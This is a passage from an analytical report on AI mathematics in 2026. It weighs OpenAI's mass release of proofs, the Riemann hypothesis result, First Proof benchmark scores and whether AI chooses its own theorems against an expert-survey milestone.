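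Journals must also decide who can be listed as an author of such a paper. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has put only its own name on its mathematical results since May, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Google DeepMind still names its researchers, as it did on a paper in *Science* in October. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement that credit and responsibility for mathematics belong to humans. David Holmes, who helped write it, points out that authors also take responsibility for mistakes and answer questions about the work. An editor who agrees could reject a paper by Claude however good the theorem is, but ESPAI's standard concerns only the theorem.

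The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case to judge as "publishable". The theorem is clearly important, but Alpöge's release is not a paper that a journal could print. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the Lean proof was the only reason to take Alpöge's note seriously. A prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. Tao had warned in a July lecture, which Understanding AI describes, that mathematics was "very, very close" to a major result that was proved and verified but that no human could explain, and Alpöge released such a result four months later.

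The ESPAI milestone requires publishable theorems, and on a strict reading this one qualifies. A referee would also want an explanation. Rubinstein has begun to write one with the help of several AI models, but his 265-page draft of 22 November still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

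## Whether AI does this routinely and finds its own theorems

In ESPAI, "routinely" could mean that AI proves many theorems publishable in top journals, solves a high share of problems chosen in advance, or is equally reliable in every field of mathematics. In 2026 the evidence was strong for the first reading and mixed for the other two.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

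*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts in the release fully solve 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and settle special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples. AI was therefore not mainly finding strange objects, as the earlier counterexamples to the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures might have suggested.

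Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. About 45% of the manuscripts had checkable code, according to Kevin Buzzard's blog, the Xena Project. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and had to repair 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

It is harder to say how many of the results a top journal would publish. Nobody seems to have graded all 372, and the available assessments are mostly first reactions to the most spectacular results. One such result is the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which says that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 (the full hypothesis lowers this to 1/2). Until October nobody had excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude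 proved the full hypothesis six weeks later. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the quasi-Riemann result, which presumably took far more computing than the others.

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, said a human would have received "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" for such work, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). The mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts gathered more than a hundred signed responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens wrote there that he had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, and called both solutions deeply creative.

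People who respond within days are likely to be the most impressed or the most alarmed, so their responses are weak evidence about the typical manuscript. In a broader measure, Leech and colleagues found that the release included 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one list, although AI models had ranked the problems.

Even if only a tenth of the 234 complete solutions are good enough for a top journal, OpenAI released about 23 such theorems in one day. By comparison, the *Annals of Mathematics* publishes a few dozen papers a year.

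### Success rates on open problems

But the model in the same release fully solved only about 6% of the problems it received, or 9% including partial progress. Success rates were even lower in two other tests on open problems.

| Test | Problems | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's October release, complete solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
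| OpenAI's October release, with partial progress | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. Its 353 problems were Erdős problems with formal statements. The second row comes from Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026, choosing them for interest and difficulty. Five AI models then tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human guidance and with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, a publicly available OpenAI model, solved two, and the other four solved none.

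Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test partly to answer complaints Terence Tao made in a lecture that summer. He said that companies announced their successes but not their failures, and that outsiders often couldn't tell how much a result had cost or how much a mathematician had guided the model. OpenAI's October release at least gives the number of attempts, but it includes the prompts for only ten of the results, and the company ran the experiment itself.

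The rates are not directly comparable. Bloom's problems were probably harder than average, because AI had already solved several Erdős problems by August, which removed some of the easier ones from his site. Two successes in 68 attempts are also compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 10%.

Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, but its October release fell far short of that. Even at 45%, the model would have failed more often than it succeeded, so someone who gave a model one particular famous conjecture in late 2026 should have expected it to fail.

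No human could meet that standard either. The problems on these lists are there because people tried and failed to solve them. A mathematician who seriously attempted fifty open problems in a career and solved 6% of them would solve three. OpenAI's model had a similar success rate but made 4,000 attempts, more than anyone could make in a lifetime. At $300 a problem, the GPT-6 Astra run in Adamczewski and Bloom's test cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 for each problem it solved. That is roughly two months' pay for a postdoctoral researcher, who would be very lucky to solve an Erdős problem in that time.

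Under ESPAI's wording, it would also be odd to require a high success rate on other people's problems. The AI is supposed to generate its own theorems, so it can drop the ones it can't prove. Mathematicians routinely do this, and nobody counts the abandoned projects against them.

### Reliability on ordinary research problems

Open problems are a poor test of reliability because some of them may be false, unprovable or centuries from being solved. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids this by using problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. The answers are not on the internet, and each problem is known to have a fairly short proof.

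| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Grading | Informal | Expert referees | Expert referees |
| Best single system | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Solved by at least one system | Up to 8 | 7 | 10 |

The first round was an experiment, and nobody checked how autonomous the companies' systems had been. Google DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to solve six problems and an OpenAI model five, while the best public models had solved two in the organisers' own trials, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems people selected the best of a few attempts to present.

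For the second round, the organisers ran four systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then graded the anonymised answers much as they would referee a journal submission (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Of the 39 answers, 17 passed, meaning they were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, did best with six. It is a harness, which is software that calls AI models many times and has them check each other's work. It would quite possibly have had seven if it had not lost one problem to repeated errors in OpenAI's service.

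The selection made the round harder than a random sample of such problems would have been. The organisers had tried the candidate problems on several public models beforehand, and none had solved any of the final ten.

By October the results were much better. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, according to First Proof's press release (2026). Astra's ten answers cost $36 and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. Three other systems did worse, including Siege, a harness from Anthropic, which solved three. Systems now lost points for wrong answers, and Siege declined to answer five problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

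*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October results because the problems and the scoring had changed. For the same reason, the rise from six to nine is not a precise measure of progress. With only ten problems, a score of nine is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The evidence across mathematical fields is similar. In June, no system made substantial progress on a metric geometry problem by Larry Guth, and none passed on the problems about matroids or von Neumann algebras. The October problems ranged from topology to statistics, and at least one system solved each. These results are encouraging, but with about one problem per field, they can't show that AI is reliable within any of them. OpenAI's 372 results also cover most broad areas of mathematics, but they show only where the model succeeded.

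The bigger limitation is that most First Proof problems would not make a top-journal paper by themselves. Among the contributors, Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had put four to five months of serious work into the project that produced their problem. But Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors found the answer to theirs within hours, and Sam Payne and Jidong Wang described theirs as "an interesting technical proposition". The best AI systems of October 2026 could therefore solve most short research problems and a few percent of famous open ones. Top-journal theorems lie between the two, and nobody has measured AI's success rate on them.

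### Stating a theorem of one's own

The milestone's last clause requires the AI to generate the theorems as well as prove them. On a weak reading, the system only has to come up with a new statement and prove it, while on a strong reading it has to choose questions and invent concepts that mathematicians value.

Some First Proof problems tested the weak reading because they left part of the statement open. One was to find the probabilities $p$ for which an inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for $p=2/k$ with $k\ge 6$, a family that appeared to be new. It also used a criterion that was a case of a well-known conjecture in combinatorics, but did not identify it as one. The human authors considered finding that connection the most important part of their own solution.

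Another problem asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, which means finding a collection of objects that the coefficients count. Three AI systems gave correct answers that differed from each other and from the human answer, which shows that AI could formulate correct new theorems by June. The referees liked ProofCouncil's answer best. They found it simpler than the human answer but "a bit more contrived and less natural", and they thought the other two were slightly unnatural as well.

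In the October release, the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if a polynomial equation has a rational solution, depends on two other new results in the release. Four of the other manuscripts cite the quasi-Riemann result. The model was proving theorems that helped prove others, which is part of what makes a theorem valuable, though it was still working on problems that OpenAI had given it.

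Searches for elliptic curves of high rank also produce new statements without new questions. The equation $y^2=x^3-2$, for example, has the solution $x=3$, $y=5$. Drawing tangents and lines through known solutions gives new ones, and every rational solution of this equation comes from that first one in this way, so its rank is 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting solutions, and so on. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

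Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. They used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which starts from a family of curves that all have fairly high rank and looks for members with extra solutions. The task suits AI well because a computer can check any proposed curve, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes it in a list of open problems chosen for that property. Nobody had written down the new curves before, so the search did produce a new theorem, that a particular curve has rank at least 32, though the question was old and the method was Elkies's.

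### Choosing the question

Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of First Proof's organisers, thinks that tests like hers leave out much of mathematics. She told Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, that people wrongly imagine mathematicians pulling a problem from "a box of conjectures" and trying to prove it. A geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, she said, but the question probably wouldn't be interesting. The second-round report, which she co-wrote, says that finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving the conjectures, but that the organisers had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do this.

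In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, says that one of his best theorems was shockingly easy to prove and not much harder to state. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. He never submitted that paper to a journal. He then used one of its definitions to settle a classical conjecture about complex reflection groups, which made his reputation. He calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who invented the definition.

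Bessis says that solving a big conjecture used to be good evidence that someone had come up with a new concept. He thinks AI breaks this link because it can search the whole literature for connections people have missed and solve problems without adding any ideas of its own. A small example comes from First Proof's second round, where Richard Schwartz set a variant of a problem about paper Möbius bands. He had already published a solution to the original problem, and three systems solved the variant by translating his proof.

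But top journals publish many papers that answer other people's questions. Schwartz's original paper, which appeared in the *Annals* in 2025, proved a conjecture that Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver made in 1977. Bessis's own career is an even better example. The *Annals* published his proof of the classical conjecture in 2015, while the paper with the definitions remains a preprint. He readily admits that the profession rewards theorems over concepts, but he thinks it should not.

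Since ESPAI's standard is what top journals accepted at the time of each survey, the reply is a good answer to anyone who says that a theorem must come with a new concept or answer a new question. But it doesn't show that the last clause can be ignored. Schwartz chose to spend about four years on Halpern and Weaver's conjecture, and nobody assigned it to him. The clause would add almost nothing if it only required a system to state what it proves, because every proof has a statement. The most sensible reading is probably that the AI must decide for itself what is worth proving, but can choose questions that others have already asked.

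There is very little evidence on whether AI finds its own theorems. People posed the unit distance, Jacobian and Riemann problems, gave the models the first two to work on, and steered them towards the third. None of the celebrated AI theorems of 2026 answers a question that an AI thought of. But in the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that generated conjectures about graphs, and mathematicians found some of them interesting enough to prove and publish. A much more capable system might well do the same and also supply the proofs, but no one seems to have run a large public test in which an AI chose what to prove without a list of problems and experts judged its choices.

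Better scores on existing tests won't answer this question. A mathematician quoted in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* points out that solving every problem on that list would put AI at or beyond the frontier of research only "for a certain type of question". Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Johnson in June that his own work on a problem belongs to a broader programme, but that "these models don't have broader agendas". The remark is more credible because his employer had reason to say otherwise, but he made it four months before the October release.
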